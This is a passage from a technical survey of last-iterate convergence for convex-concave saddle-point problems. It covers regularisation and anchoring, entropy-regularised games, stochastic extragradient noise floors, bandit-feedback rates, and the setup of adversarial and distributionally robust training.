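which gives about (1.089, 0.891), at distance 0.141 from (1, 1). The table shows how the weight affects this distance and the speed of GDA with its best step size.

| Weight mu | Distance from the regularised saddle to (1, 1) | GDA steps to come 1,000 times closer to the regularised saddle |
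|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.141 | 1,390 |
| 0.01 | 0.0141 | 138,000 |

Reducing the bias tenfold takes about a hundred times as many steps.

### How large the bias can be

Let z_mu be the regularised saddle, z* a saddle point of f, and D the distance from the centre to z*. Since F_mu(z_mu) = 0, we have F(z_mu) = −mu·(z_mu − a). Monotonicity of F then gives

0 ≤ ⟨F(z_mu) − F(z*), z_mu − z*⟩ = −mu·⟨z_mu − a, z_mu − z*⟩.

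The lines from z_mu to the centre and to z* therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and hence, as Chen also shows,

|z_mu − z*|² + |z_mu − a|² ≤ D².

In the example the angle is exactly 90 degrees, and 0.141² + 1.407² ≈ 2 = D². With constraints, adding the variational inequalities of the two problems gives the same result.

Because |F(z_mu)| equals mu·|z_mu − a|, the gradient norm at the regularised saddle z_mu is at most mu·D. The distance from z_mu to z* can be much larger. For f = 0.01·(x − 1)(y − 1) with mu = 0.01 and a = (0, 0), the regularised saddle is (1, 0), where the gradient norm is 0.01 but the distance to z* = (1, 1) is 1.

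As mu goes to 0, z_mu converges to the solution nearest to the centre. By the inequality, no solution is closer to the centre than z_mu. Since F(z_mu) also goes to 0, every cluster point of z_mu is a solution, so it must be the nearest one. If a problem has many saddle points, the centre therefore determines which one the method approaches.

### The cost of a given accuracy

Suppose we want a gradient norm of at most ε. By the Lipschitz condition,

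|F(z)| ≤ mu·D + L·|z − z_mu|.

With mu = ε/(2D), the first term is ε/2, so the method has to bring z within ε/(2L) of z_mu. EG starts at the centre, at most D from z_mu, and with step size 1/(4(L + mu)) each step multiplies this distance by at most 1 − mu/(8(L + mu)). It therefore needs about

16·(LD/ε)·ln(2LD/ε)

steps. GDA's step count grows with the square of the condition number, so it needs order (LD/ε)²·log(LD/ε). The next table lists the number of steps after which the proven bounds reach ε, with LD = 1.

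| Target ε | Plain EG | EG with a fixed regulariser | Anchored EG, varying step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 500 | 52 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 8,500 | 520 |
| 0.001 | 4,000,000 | 122,000 | 5,200 |

Regularised EG has a better guarantee than plain EG when the target error is small, and matches anchored EG up to a logarithm and a constant. In practice, though, the user must choose mu before the run, and the right choice depends on the unknown D. If mu is too large, the error stops falling at a level of up to mu·D, however long the run is. If mu is too small, the run is needlessly slow.

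### Entropy and the quantal response equilibrium

For probability vectors, the usual regulariser is the entropy H(p), the sum of −p_i·ln p_i over all actions. It is 0 when one action has all the probability and ln n when n actions are equally likely. The regularised payoff is

x'Gy − tau·H(x) + tau·H(y),

so both players gain from mixing their actions. Its saddle point is the quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe players whose payoffs contain random noise. It is unique for every tau > 0 and satisfies

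x_i proportional to exp(−(Gy)_i/tau), y_j proportional to exp((G'x)_j/tau).

At a QRE, every action has positive probability, and better actions have more. In the two-by-two game on which OMWU is slow, with delta = 0.01, the minimiser plays row 1 with probability 0.990 at the Nash equilibrium and the maximiser plays column 1 with probability 0.495. At the QRE with tau = 0.1, these probabilities are about 0.897 and 0.281.

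To bound the bias, compare what the players could gain with and without the entropy terms. For any alternative strategies u and v,

x'Gv − u'Gy = (the same difference for the regularised payoff) + tau·(H(x) + H(y) − H(u) − H(v)).

Entropies lie between 0 and ln n for the minimiser, and between 0 and ln m for the maximiser. Therefore

duality gap ≤ regularised gap + tau·(ln n + ln m).

The regularised gap is 0 at the QRE, so the true gap there is at most tau·(ln n + ln m). In the example, this bound is 0.139 and the actual gap is 0.049. *The Harder Path* (2026) notes that the bias is also at most proportional to tau if the regulariser is the KL divergence from an arbitrary fixed strategy.

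Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, gave two methods that converge linearly to the QRE. Both use the update

x_{t+1,i} proportional to x_{t,i}^(1 − eta·tau)·exp(−eta·(Gy')_i),

where y' is the opponent's trial strategy, and the maximiser's update is symmetric. One method computes a new gradient for the trial step, as EG does, and the other is a regularised OMWU that reuses the previous gradient. If z_tau is the QRE, then for small enough steps

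KL(z_tau, z_t) ≤ (1 − eta·tau)^t·KL(z_tau, z_0).

For OMWU, eta can be as large as 1/(4M), where M is the largest absolute payoff and tau is at most M.

The proof is short for an idealised version in which y' is the opponent's next strategy y_{t+1}, as in a proximal point step. Taking logarithms of the update and inserting the QRE condition gives

ln x_{t+1} − (1 − eta·tau)·ln x_t − eta·tau·ln x_tau = −eta·G(y_{t+1} − y_tau) + constant.

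The equation for y has +eta·G'(x_{t+1} − x_tau) on the right. We take the inner product of the first equation with x_{t+1} − x_tau and of the second with y_{t+1} − y_tau, and add the results. The constants drop out because probabilities sum to 1, and the two payoff terms cancel. The rest rearranges to

KL(z_tau, z_{t+1}) = (1 − eta·tau)·KL(z_tau, z_t) − (1 − eta·tau)·KL(z_{t+1}, z_t) − eta·tau·KL(z_{t+1}, z_tau),

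and the last two terms only help. With eta = 1/tau, a single idealised step would land on the QRE. The practical methods replace y_{t+1} with the trial strategy, and this approximation limits their step size.

The exponent 1 − eta·tau also removes the cause of OMWU's slowness. From a uniform start, x_T depends on a weighted sum of past losses in which a loss from k steps ago has weight (1 − eta·tau)^k. Old advantages therefore fade at a rate that tau determines, whereas in plain OMWU they persist.

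To reach a duality gap of ε, Cen and colleagues set tau = ε/(4(ln n + ln m)), and the last iterate then needs order M/ε steps, up to logarithms. The bound doesn't require a unique equilibrium and depends on the payoffs only through M. The slow two-by-two game rules out such a bound for plain OMWU. In any two-by-two game with payoffs between −1 and 1, the theorem guarantees that regularised OMWU reaches a gap of 0.01 after about 28,000 steps. By comparison, about 280 steps suffice when payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and both players play the running average of a private OMWU run. Regularised OMWU also keeps a regret guarantee of order √(T·log T) against an arbitrary opponent.

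Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) adapt the two-gradient method to language models in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* and replace the entropy with a KL penalty.

### Regularising only one player

If the players have different regularisation weights, the contraction factor of Cen and colleagues depends on the smaller one, so their theorem gives no linear rate when one weight is 0. In *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization*, Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025) proved a linear rate for bilinear games on polytopes in this case. They also proved that the regularised player's strategy has no bias if that player's weight is small enough.

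In the example f = (x − 1)(y − 1), adding only (mu/2)·x² leaves the equation x − 1 = 0 unchanged. With mu = 0.1 the saddle point moves to (1, 0.9), so x is exact and only y is wrong. A second run that regularises only y gives the exact y = 1.

On a polytope this follows from the growth property behind SP-MS, which says that the minimiser's worst-case loss rises with slope at least alpha > 0 away from the optimal strategies. Moving a distance d can lower the regulariser (mu/2)·|x|² by at most mu·R·d, where R is the largest length of an allowed x. If mu < alpha/R, the loss rises by more than the regulariser can fall, so the regularised optimum is still an optimal strategy of the original problem.

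In the slow two-by-two game, this condition allows weights up to 0.35 for the minimiser, but by direct calculation p stays at exactly 0.990 up to a weight of about 0.51. In a biased rock-paper-scissors game, regularising one player gives the exact strategy for all weights below 2.5, whereas regularising both misses the equilibrium for every positive weight.

Abe and colleagues use alternating GDA with the extra term in one player's gradient. If the threshold alpha/R is unknown, their procedure halves the weight until the duality gap is small enough. The number of halvings does not depend on ε, so the total step count is of order log(1/ε). However, the threshold can be arbitrarily small, and the procedure may then need more steps than methods that regularise both players.

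In the paper's tests on five games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker, a variant of the method was at least as fast as the alternatives, even counting both runs. The paper has no convergence proof for this variant. Regularising both players left the error stuck above zero.

### Shrinking the weight in stages

For general convex-concave problems, the bias disappears only if the weight or the centre changes during the run. One option is to solve the regularised problem approximately, lower the weight, and continue from the current point. Chen shows that lowering the weight from mu_1 to mu_2 moves the regularised saddle point by at most (1 − mu_2/mu_1)·D, so halving the weight moves it by at most D/2.

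A simple rule for reducing mu does not depend on D or ε. It starts at the centre a with mu = L, runs EG with step size 1/(8L), and halves mu whenever |F_mu(z)| has fallen to a quarter of its value at the start of the stage. If a stage ends with |F_mu(z)| ≤ mu·D, then by strong monotonicity z is within D of z_mu, and so within 2D of a. Halving the weight changes F_mu(z) by (mu/2)·(z − a), so the norm rises to at most 2·mu·D. The next stage reduces it to a quarter of that, at most (mu/2)·D, which is the same condition for the new weight.

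By Chen's calculations, each EG step multiplies |F_mu| by at most 1 − mu/(16L), so a stage takes at most about 22·L/mu steps. This bound doubles from one stage to the next, so all stages together take at most about 44·L/mu steps, where mu is the last stage's weight. At the end of a stage |F(z)| is at most 3·mu·D, so reaching |F(z)| ≤ ε takes about 133·LD/ε steps in total. The logarithmic factor that comes with a fixed weight disappears because each stage only has to reduce the error by a constant factor.

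*The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2022) shrinks the regulariser's weight in stages for games in which players move in turn with hidden information, such as poker. It proves that the last iterate's duality gap and its distance to the equilibria both fall like 1/t, up to logarithmic factors, though the constant for the distance depends on the payoffs.

Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* that step sizes are hard to choose when the regularisation weight shrinks, and that poor choices often make such methods slow. GDA has this difficulty because its largest stable step is of order mu/L² and must shrink along with the weight.

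### Re-centring the regulariser

The weight can also stay fixed while the centre moves. Each round solves the regularised problem with centre a_k and uses its saddle point as the next centre a_{k+1}. This is the proximal point method with step size 1/mu. On f = (x − 1)(y − 1) with mu = 0.1, each round multiplies the distance to (1, 1) by 1/√101. If the first centre is the origin, the distance falls from 1.41 to 0.141, then to 0.0140 and 0.0014.

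After an exact round, the gradient norm is mu times the distance the centre just moved. By the proximal point identity, the squares of these moves add up to at most D², and no move is longer than the one before. After K exact rounds the gradient norm is therefore at most mu·D/√K. If the error bound |F(z)| ≥ c·dist(z, Z*) holds, each round also shrinks the squared distance to the solutions by a factor of at least 1 + c²/mu², so convergence is linear.

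With mu = c, each round halves the squared distance, and EG solves the inner problem in order L/c steps, up to a logarithm. Re-centring therefore improves on plain EG by about as much as restarting an anchored method does. However, re-centring works best when mu is close to c, while the restart rule can be used without knowing c.

Abe, Ariu and colleagues analysed a practical version for games with bounded strategy sets. It takes plain gradient steps on the regularised problem and resets the centre every T_σ steps, with T_σ of order ln T. With exact gradients and a constant step size, the gap of the last iterate is of order ln T/√T. They credit the idea to Perolat and colleagues (2021), who proved convergence without a rate.

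Re-centring is also used where no proof covers it. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2025) resets the reference strategy at each decision point after a fixed number of visits, which improved the last iterate on a small poker game.

The game-playing agent in *NashDreamer* (2026) uses magnetic mirror descent, which penalises the KL divergence from a "magnet" strategy. The magnet stays fixed at the uniform strategy, so the method converges to a QRE, which a best-responding opponent can still exploit. According to the paper, there are no known convergence results for this method when the magnet moves or the penalty's weight shrinks.

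### Anchoring as a weight that shrinks at every step

The weight can also shrink after every step, without waiting for a stage to finish. A GDA step on the regularised problem with weight mu_t and centre z_0 is

z_{t+1} = z_t − eta_t·(F(z_t) + mu_t·(z_t − z_0)) = z_t − eta_t·F(z_t) + beta_t·(z_0 − z_t), with beta_t = eta_t·mu_t.

Anchored GDA adds a quadratic term that fades over time, which is called Tikhonov regularisation. The implied weight of this term is mu_t = beta_t/eta_t, which equals γL/√(t + γ) in the schedule of Surina and colleagues.

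Chen's anchored form of EG is also an EG step on the regularised problem. With eta = 1/(8L) and beta_t = 4/(t + 32), the regularisation weight is 32L/(t + 32). It starts at L, as in the staged rule, and then falls like 1/t.

The regularised view gives a short proof of the 1/t rate. Let G_t(z) = eta·F(z) + beta_t·(z − z_0), and let E_t = |G_{t−1}(z_t)| be the regularised error just after a step.

An EG step on G_t multiplies |G_t| by at most 1 − beta_t/2. The proof is the earlier one that EG's gradient norm never increases, with strong monotonicity in place of monotonicity. Between steps the operator changes, and |G_t(z_t)| exceeds E_t by at most (beta_{t−1} − beta_t)·|z_t − z_0|. The regularised saddle moves slowly enough for the iterates to follow it, so |z_t − z_0| stays below 2D. Together,

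E_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 2/(t + 32))·(E_t + 8D/((t + 31)(t + 32))).

If E_t ≤ 8D/(t + 31), the right side is at most

8D·(t + 30)(t + 33)/((t + 31)(t + 32)²),

which is less than 8D/(t + 32) because (t + 30)(t + 33) is smaller than (t + 31)(t + 32) by 2. So the bound continues to hold at every step. Subtracting the regulariser then gives

|F(z_t)| ≤ (E_t + 2·beta_{t−1}·D)/eta ≤ 128·LD/(t + 31).

Half of the constant 128 comes from the error in following the moving saddle, and half from the bias.

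The proof also shows why the weight falls like 1/t and no faster. The pull towards the regularised saddle multiplies the error by about 1 − beta_t/2 at each step. The product of these factors goes to 0 when beta_t is of order 1/t, but stays above a positive constant when beta_t = 1/t², so with the faster decay much of the initial error could remain on a weakly coupled problem.

### Comparing the approaches

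The guarantees below are for the last iterate with exact gradients. Those for re-centring and for one regularised player concern bounded sets.

| Approach | Guarantee | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Linear rate to a shifted point, gradient norm there at most mu·D | mu, which depends on D and ε |
| Weight halved in stages, with EG | Order LD/T | A rule for ending each stage |
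| Re-centring with GDA steps | Gap of order ln T/√T | mu, the step size and the reset interval |
| Weight shrinking at every step (anchored EG) | Order LD/T | Step size, from L |
| One player regularised | Linear rate to an exact strategy on bilinear games | mu below a threshold, or repeated halving |

Anchoring is the easiest to tune because its schedule depends only on L, but that schedule is the same on easy problems as on hard ones. On f = (x − 1)(y − 1), Chen's version of EG needs about 45,000 steps to reach a gradient norm of 0.001, because the weight has to fall to about 0.0007 first. Under the staged rule, the weight can fall as soon as the iterates are close to the regularised saddle. No stage takes more than about 180 steps on this problem, so the rule reaches the same accuracy in roughly 1,500 steps.

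## What noisy gradients do to the final iterate

The rates so far assume exact gradients. In machine learning, each gradient usually comes from a random sample of the data, so the algorithm receives F(z) + ξ, where the noise ξ has mean zero and expected squared length at most σ². With a constant step size, the error of the last iterate then stops falling at a positive level called the noise floor. Smaller steps lower this floor under strong monotonicity, but on f = xy the floor of EG and OGDA stays at about σ² however small the steps are.

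### The noise floor under strong monotonicity

Take one GDA step with a noisy gradient. The noise has mean zero, so it adds only its own squared length to the earlier bound:

E|z_{t+1} − z*|² ≤ (1 − 2·eta·mu + eta²L²)·E|z_t − z*|² + eta²σ²,

where E is the expected value. For eta up to mu/L² the bracket is at most 1 − eta·mu. Adding up the noise terms as a geometric series gives

E|z_t − z*|² ≤ (1 − eta·mu)^t·|z_0 − z*|² + eta·σ²/mu.

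The first term shrinks linearly, and the second, the floor, is proportional to the step size and the variance. The floors of EG and OGDA have the same order. The table uses the earlier example with L = 1, where the one-step bound is exact, and sets mu = 0.1 and σ = 1.

| Step size | Floor for the squared distance | Steps to shrink the first term 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 690 |
| 0.01 | 0.053 | 3,600 |
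| 0.001 | 0.0050 | 35,000 |

*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2022) proves a similar bound with the floor 2·eta·σ*²/mu, where σ*² is the noise variance at the solution only. If the noise vanishes there, as it can when a model fits every training example perfectly, the floor is zero and convergence stays linear.

Otherwise the step size has to decrease. With eta_t = 2/(mu(t + b)) and b = 2·kappa², the one-step bound and an induction give

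E|z_t − z*|² ≤ C/(t + b), where C is the larger of 4σ²/mu² and b·|z_0 − z*|².

Decreasing steps reach the solution, but only at a sublinear rate. No method can improve on the order σ²/(mu²·t), because when F(z) = mu(z − z*), each noisy gradient amounts to one measurement of z* with variance σ²/mu², and t such measurements can't locate z* more precisely. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent and Consensus Optimization for Smooth Games* (2021) keeps the step constant during the linear phase and gives a rule for when to start decreasing it.

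### Why the average cancels noise

Suppose F is linear up to a constant. Adding up T noisy GDA steps and dividing by eta·T gives

F(z̄) = (z_0 − z_T)/(eta·T) − (average of the T noise vectors),

where z̄ is the average of the iterates. The average noise has typical length σ/√T, so as long as z_T stays bounded, the gradient at z̄ goes to zero even with a constant step. The last iterate has no such cancellation over the whole run. The contraction erases old noise after about 1/(eta·mu) steps, so z_T contains only the noise of that many recent steps. Each of them contributes eta²σ² to the squared distance, which adds up to the floor eta·σ²/mu.

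If F is not linear, the gradient at the average differs from the average gradient, so averaging leaves a bias that depends on the step size. *Stochastic Methods in Variational Inequalities* (Vlatakis Gkaragkounis, 2023) shows that the average iterate of constant-step stochastic GDA and EG is asymptotically normal. Richardson-Romberg extrapolation combines the averages of runs with different step sizes so that their leading biases cancel, which brings the result closer to the solution.

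### Stochastic EG and OGDA on f = xy

Without strong monotonicity, EG's pull towards the saddle is only of order eta² per step, the same order as the squared noise. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, worked this out for f = xy with noise of variance σ² in the x-gradient. The expected squared distance r_t satisfies

r_{t+1} = (1 − eta² + eta⁴)·r_t + (1 + eta²)·eta²·σ².

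For constant eta it converges to σ²(1 + eta²)/(1 − eta²), which is 1.02·σ² at eta = 0.1 and 1.0002·σ² at eta = 0.01. Decreasing steps do not help either. Subtracting σ² from both sides gives

r_{t+1} − σ² = (1 − eta²+ eta⁴)·(r_t − σ²) + 2·eta⁴·σ²,

and the right side is nonnegative whenever r_t ≥ σ². A run that starts at least σ away from the saddle therefore never has an expected squared distance below σ², even if eta changes at every step. OGDA has the same difficulty. In the long run it also contracts the squared distance by about eta² per step, and each noise vector moves the iterate by about eta·ξ in total, so its floor is also about σ² for small eta.

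On unconstrained bilinear problems, the averaged iterate of EG with a constant step size does converge. Li, Ma and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* that it comes within order 1/√K of the solution after K steps. If the user knows a lower bound on the smallest singular value, restarting from the average makes the influence of the starting point decay exponentially.

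### A longer trial step

Hsieh and colleagues fixed the problem with the last iterate by giving the trial step its own step size γ, larger than the update step size eta. On xy, each iteration then multiplies the expected squared distance to the saddle point by 1 − 2·eta·γ + eta²(1 + γ²), and the noise adds eta²(1 + γ²)σ². The contraction is now of order eta·γ while the added noise is still of order eta², so for small eta the expected squared distance settles at about eta(1 + γ²)σ²/(2γ). With γ = 0.5 and eta = 0.01, this is about 0.013·σ².

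Stochastic extragradient can use one step size, γ, for the exploration step and another, η, for the update. If η decreases much faster than γ, the last iterate converges with probability 1 on every unconstrained smooth convex-concave problem. Its squared distance to the solution set shrinks at a rate of 1/t on bilinear problems and t^(−1/3) under an error bound.

This repair requires a fresh sample for each of the two gradients in a step. Many implementations reuse one sample, which takes less work. *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Yoon and Loizou, 2026) constructs a problem on which the same-sample version diverges even with the longer trial step. A special case of one of its test problems shows why this can happen. Let F(z) = (y, −x), and let each sample be F(z) + 2z or F(z) − 2z with probability 1/2. EG's inward move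 comes from applying the operator twice. With independent samples, the expected result is F(F(z)) = −z, which points towards the saddle. With a shared sample, the two ±2z terms always have the same sign and add 4z, so the expected result is 3z, which points away from the saddle.

Yoon and Loizou also found that on other problems the same-sample version converges and the independent one is unstable, so neither is always better. With steps that shrink like 1/√t, even the averaged iterate can diverge on unbounded sets if the variance grows with the distance from the solution.

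### Regularising the noisy problem

Zheng and colleagues restore strong monotonicity by adding a quadratic regulariser of weight τ, centred at the origin, and run stochastic EG or OGDA on the regularised problem. A larger τ reduces the error from noise but increases the bias. With steps η_t = 2/(τ(t + b)), the calculation for decreasing steps gives a distance of order σ/(τ√T) to the regularised saddle after T steps, while the bias in the gap is of order τ. Setting τ = T^(−1/4) makes both errors of order T^(−1/4).

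This rate requires knowing T in advance. It holds for the expected restricted gap, with comparison sets large enough to cover the iterates' typical distance from a solution. On bounded sets, the restricted gap is the ordinary duality gap. Without constraints, the gradient norm converges at the same rate.

If T is unknown, τ must shrink during the run, which adds a third error because the regularised saddle moves. Let eta_t fall like t^(−a) and τ_t like t^(−d). Then

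- the noise keeps the iterates at a distance of order √(eta_t/τ_t) = t^(−(a−d)/2) from the regularised saddle,
- the saddle moves by order 1/t per step and the iterates close a fraction eta_t·τ_t of the distance, so they lag behind by order t^(−(1−a−d)),
- the bias is of order t^(−d).

The best choice, a = 3/5 and d = 1/5, makes all three t^(−1/5), which is Zheng and colleagues' rate for the restricted gap. Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as many steps, compared with 16 times at a rate of T^(−1/4).

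For EG without constraints, comparing the noisy run with a noiseless run on the same schedule avoids the loss, because it removes the need to bound the distance to the moving saddle. With a = 3/4 and d = 1/4, the gradient norm falls like t^(−1/4) without knowledge of T. The argument does not extend to OGDA or to constrained problems.

### Averaging the gradients instead of the iterates

The rate T^(−1/4) is not the limit for a final point. A lower bound of Foster and colleagues from 2019 says that a squared gradient norm of ε requires at least order σ²/ε noisy gradients, which allows a norm of order σ/√T. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries*, reach this order with a method they call VRAF. It is anchored GDA with a running estimate v_t in place of the gradient:

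v_{t+1} = F_ξ(z_{t+1}) + (1 − γ_{t+1})·(v_t − F_ξ(z_t)).

Here F_ξ is the gradient on one sample, evaluated at both the new and the old point. The difference F_ξ(z_{t+1}) − F_ξ(z_t) carries the old estimate to the new point and has little noise if the iterates move slowly. Since γ_t falls like 1/t, v_t averages noise over the whole run, much as an averaged iterate does. The last iterate satisfies

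E|F(z_T)|² ≤ 35·(M²D² + σ²)/(T + 2),

where M² is L² plus the squared Lipschitz constant of the noise.

Even without noise, the method has the slow 1/T rate of anchored GDA for the squared gradient norm, while anchored EG reaches 1/T². Lee and Kim proved that no method can guarantee order LD/√ε + σ²/ε gradients, which would be the best possible order in both terms, even for problems with two variables. In their family of hard problems, this formula gives 304·m² gradients, but any method needs at least order m²·log m, where m can be arbitrarily large.

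Their other method, RRSEG, comes within logarithmic factors of this target. It takes one stochastic EG step on a regularised problem, adds another regularising term centred at the new iterate, and repeats. A term centred exactly at the regularised problem's saddle point would not move that point, so terms centred near it can make the problem more strongly monotone with little extra bias. RRSEG relies on the same noise assumptions as Zheng and colleagues and allows constraints. On a bounded set, its bound on the tangent residual also gives a duality gap of order 1/√T up to logarithms. It outputs a corrected version of the final iterate, and its parameters depend on T.

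Yoon and Loizou (2026), in *Dual-Anchor Acceleration Is Near-Optimal for Stochastic Monotone Root-Finding*, start from a different accelerated method for a run of N steps:

z_{k+1} = z_k + ((N − k − 1)/(N − k))·(S(z_k) − S(z_{k−1})),

where S is approximately a proximal point step. The variance from step k enters the final bound with weight 1/((N − k)(N − k − 1)), so early noise matters very little. The method therefore uses few samples in early steps and many in late ones. It needs order σ²/ε² gradients, times a squared logarithm, for a gradient norm of ε, and this order also matches the lower bound up to logarithms. However, every sampled operator must be monotone, which excludes examples like F(z) − 2z.

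| Method | Error measure | Order after T gradients | Is the order optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised EG or OGDA, T known | Restricted gap | T^(−1/4) | No, on bounded sets |
| Regularised EG or OGDA, T unknown | Restricted gap | T^(−1/5) | No proof of optimality |
| VRAF | Gradient norm | T^(−1/2) | Yes |
| RRSEG | Gradient norm | T^(−1/2), up to logarithms | Up to logarithms |
| Dual anchoring | Gradient norm | T^(−1/2), up to logarithms | Up to logarithms |

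### Players who see only their payoffs

In a repeated matrix game, a player may receive even less information than a noisy gradient. Under bandit feedback, each player draws an action from their current strategy and observes only the resulting loss, not the opponent's action. A player can still estimate the gradient by dividing the observed loss by the probability of the action played and setting the other entries to zero. This estimate is correct on average, but its variance grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero.

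For average strategies the best rate is still of order T^(−1/2). *The Harder Path* proves that the strategies actually played cannot converge that fast. In its hard games the minimiser's loss is 0 or 1, and the probability of a loss is

[2/3 − h, 1/3 + h; 1/3, 2/3],

where h is a small number whose sign the minimiser doesn't know. The maximiser's optimal strategy is half and half for every h, while the minimiser's depends on h. If the maximiser plays column 1 with probability 1/2 + a_t, the average losses of the two rows are

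1/2 + a_t/3 − 2·a_t·h and 1/2 − a_t/3.

The sign of h affects the minimiser's losses only through the product a_t·h. If the maximiser plays optimally, a_t = 0 and the minimiser learns nothing about the sign. To determine it, the minimiser needs the sum of (a_t·h)² over the rounds to reach some constant. If the gap is at most of order t^(−r) in every round, then so is a_t, and the squares a_t² add up to at most about T^(1−2r). The minimiser must also recognise an h of size T^(−r), which requires T^(1−2r)·T^(−2r) to stay above a constant, so r can be at most 1/4.

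The bound is t^(−1/4) for the root mean square of the gap and t^(−1/3) for its mean. The mean can shrink faster because the players can explore with probability t^(−1/3) and play nearly optimally otherwise. Both orders are optimal up to logarithms, since *The Harder Path* also gives algorithms that reach them. These algorithms require the players to share a random seed so that both explore in the same rounds. Another algorithm in the paper needs no shared seed but reaches T^(−1/4) only near a horizon T fixed in advance.

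The same team removed both requirements in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026). They regularise with the log-barrier, which is minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. Its curvature at probability p is 1/p². Measured relative to this curvature, the gradient estimate loses its factor of 1/p and stays bounded however small p is. Their step size falls like t^(−3/4) and their regularisation weight like t^(−1/4), up to a logarithm, the same exponents as in Zheng and colleagues' method for EG without constraints.

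The proof tracks the regularised gradient instead of the distance to the moving solution. In a simplified version without constraints, its expected squared norm u_t satisfies

u_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/t)·u_t + constant·t^(−3/2),

which gives u_t of order t^(−1/2), and so a norm of order t^(−1/4). With high probability, the full method's gap is below a constant times t^(−1/4), up to logarithms, in every round. The order matches the lower bound, though Fiegel and colleagues expect the constants in their theory to be large.

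*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same order with high probability for bilinear games on general bounded convex sets. The players observe the exact value x'Gy of the strategies they choose, not the payoff of sampled actions. The method extends the technique of playing the running average of a private run. In phase t, a player uses the average x̄ in about half of the rounds and (1 − λ)x̄ + λz in the others, where z is a random exploration point and λ = 1/t². The difference between the two payoffs, divided by λ, measures how good z is. Phase t lasts about t³ rounds and ends with a gap of order 1/t. After T rounds the players are in phase number about T^(1/4), which gives the rate. The lower bound from *The Harder Path* concerns sampled payoffs, so it does not show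 that this rate is optimal.

The slow rate for sampled payoffs applies only when players cannot see their opponent's actions. A player who sees them can estimate every entry of the payoff table directly. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) proves a last-iterate rate of order t^(−1/2) in this case, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible dependence on t.

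## Adversarial training and distributionally robust training

Both methods train a model against an opponent who makes the training data harder. In distributionally robust training, the opponent changes the weights of individual examples or groups of examples. In adversarial training, the opponent alters the inputs themselves, for instance by slightly changing every pixel of an image. Reweighting gives a convex-concave problem whenever the loss is convex, and two common penalties give it a linear rate. Altering inputs generally does not give a convex-concave problem, even for a linear model. With a neural network, neither problem is convex-concave.

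### The two objectives

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) looks for the decision w with the smallest expected loss under the worst distribution in a given set:

min over w, max over P in the set, of E_P[loss(w, Z)],

where Z is a random data point drawn from P. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

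In machine learning, the set often contains only reweightings of the training data. Suppose that the data fall into m groups, such as patients from different hospitals, and let R_g(w) be the average loss on group g. The objective is then

f(w, q) = q_1·R_1(w) + ... + q_m·R_m(w),

where the opponent chooses the probability vector q. The opponent's best response puts all the weight on the group with the largest loss, so the model minimises the worst group's loss. Each of n examples can also form its own group. If no weight may exceed 2/n, the best response spreads the weight over the half of the examples with the largest losses.

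The objective of adversarial training is

min over w of the average over i of [max over |d_i| ≤ δ of loss(w; x_i + d_i, y_i)],

where x_i is an input, y_i its label, and d_i a perturbation of size at most δ. The norm |d_i| is often the largest change in any coordinate.

### Which problems are convex-concave

The group objective is linear in q, so it is concave in q whatever the losses are. For fixed q it is a weighted sum of the group losses with nonnegative weights, so it is convex in w if every R_g is convex, even if none is strongly convex.

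Without extra curvature, the known guarantees for this problem are sublinear. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that reaches a duality gap of ε with order m·√(n·ln m)/ε computations, where m is the number of groups and n is the average number of examples per group. Stochastic mirror descent, the standard baseline, needs order m·ln m/ε². With 10 groups of 10,000 examples, ε = 0.001 and hidden constants set to 1, these bounds are 1.5 million and 23 million computations. Each further digit of accuracy multiplies the first bound by ten and the second by a hundred.

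With input perturbations, the training problem is not convex-concave even for a linear classifier. Take the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)) with z = y·(x + d)·w, and set x = 0 and y = w = 1. At d = −1, 0 and 1 the loss is 1.31, 0.69 and 0.31. The middle value is below the average of the outer two, 0.81, so the loss is convex in the perturbation d, but convex-concave theory applies only if it is concave in d.

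A saddle point may then fail to exist. In linear regression with one example, x = 1 and y = 1, let the loss be (1 − (1 + d)·w)² with d between −1/2 and 1/2. If the model moves first, its best choice is w = 1, and the opponent can then raise the loss to 1/4 with d = 1/2 or d = −1/2. If the opponent moves first, the model sets w = 1/(1 + d) and the loss is 0.

The problem has a saddle point again if the opponent can randomise. If d is 1/2 with probability 1/4 and −1/2 with probability 3/4, then w = 1 minimises the expected loss, which is again 1/4. The opponent now chooses a distribution over perturbed data, so this is a DRO problem whose objective is linear in that distribution. However, the distribution is over a continuum, so an algorithm can represent it only approximately.

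For linear models there is a better way, because the inner maximum has a closed form. Let h be a convex, non-increasing loss of the margin y·x'w. The worst perturbation lowers the margin by δ·‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w: the sum of absolute values if the attack limits the largest change, and the ordinary length if it limits the length of d. The worst-case loss is therefore

h(y·x'w − δ·‖w‖*).

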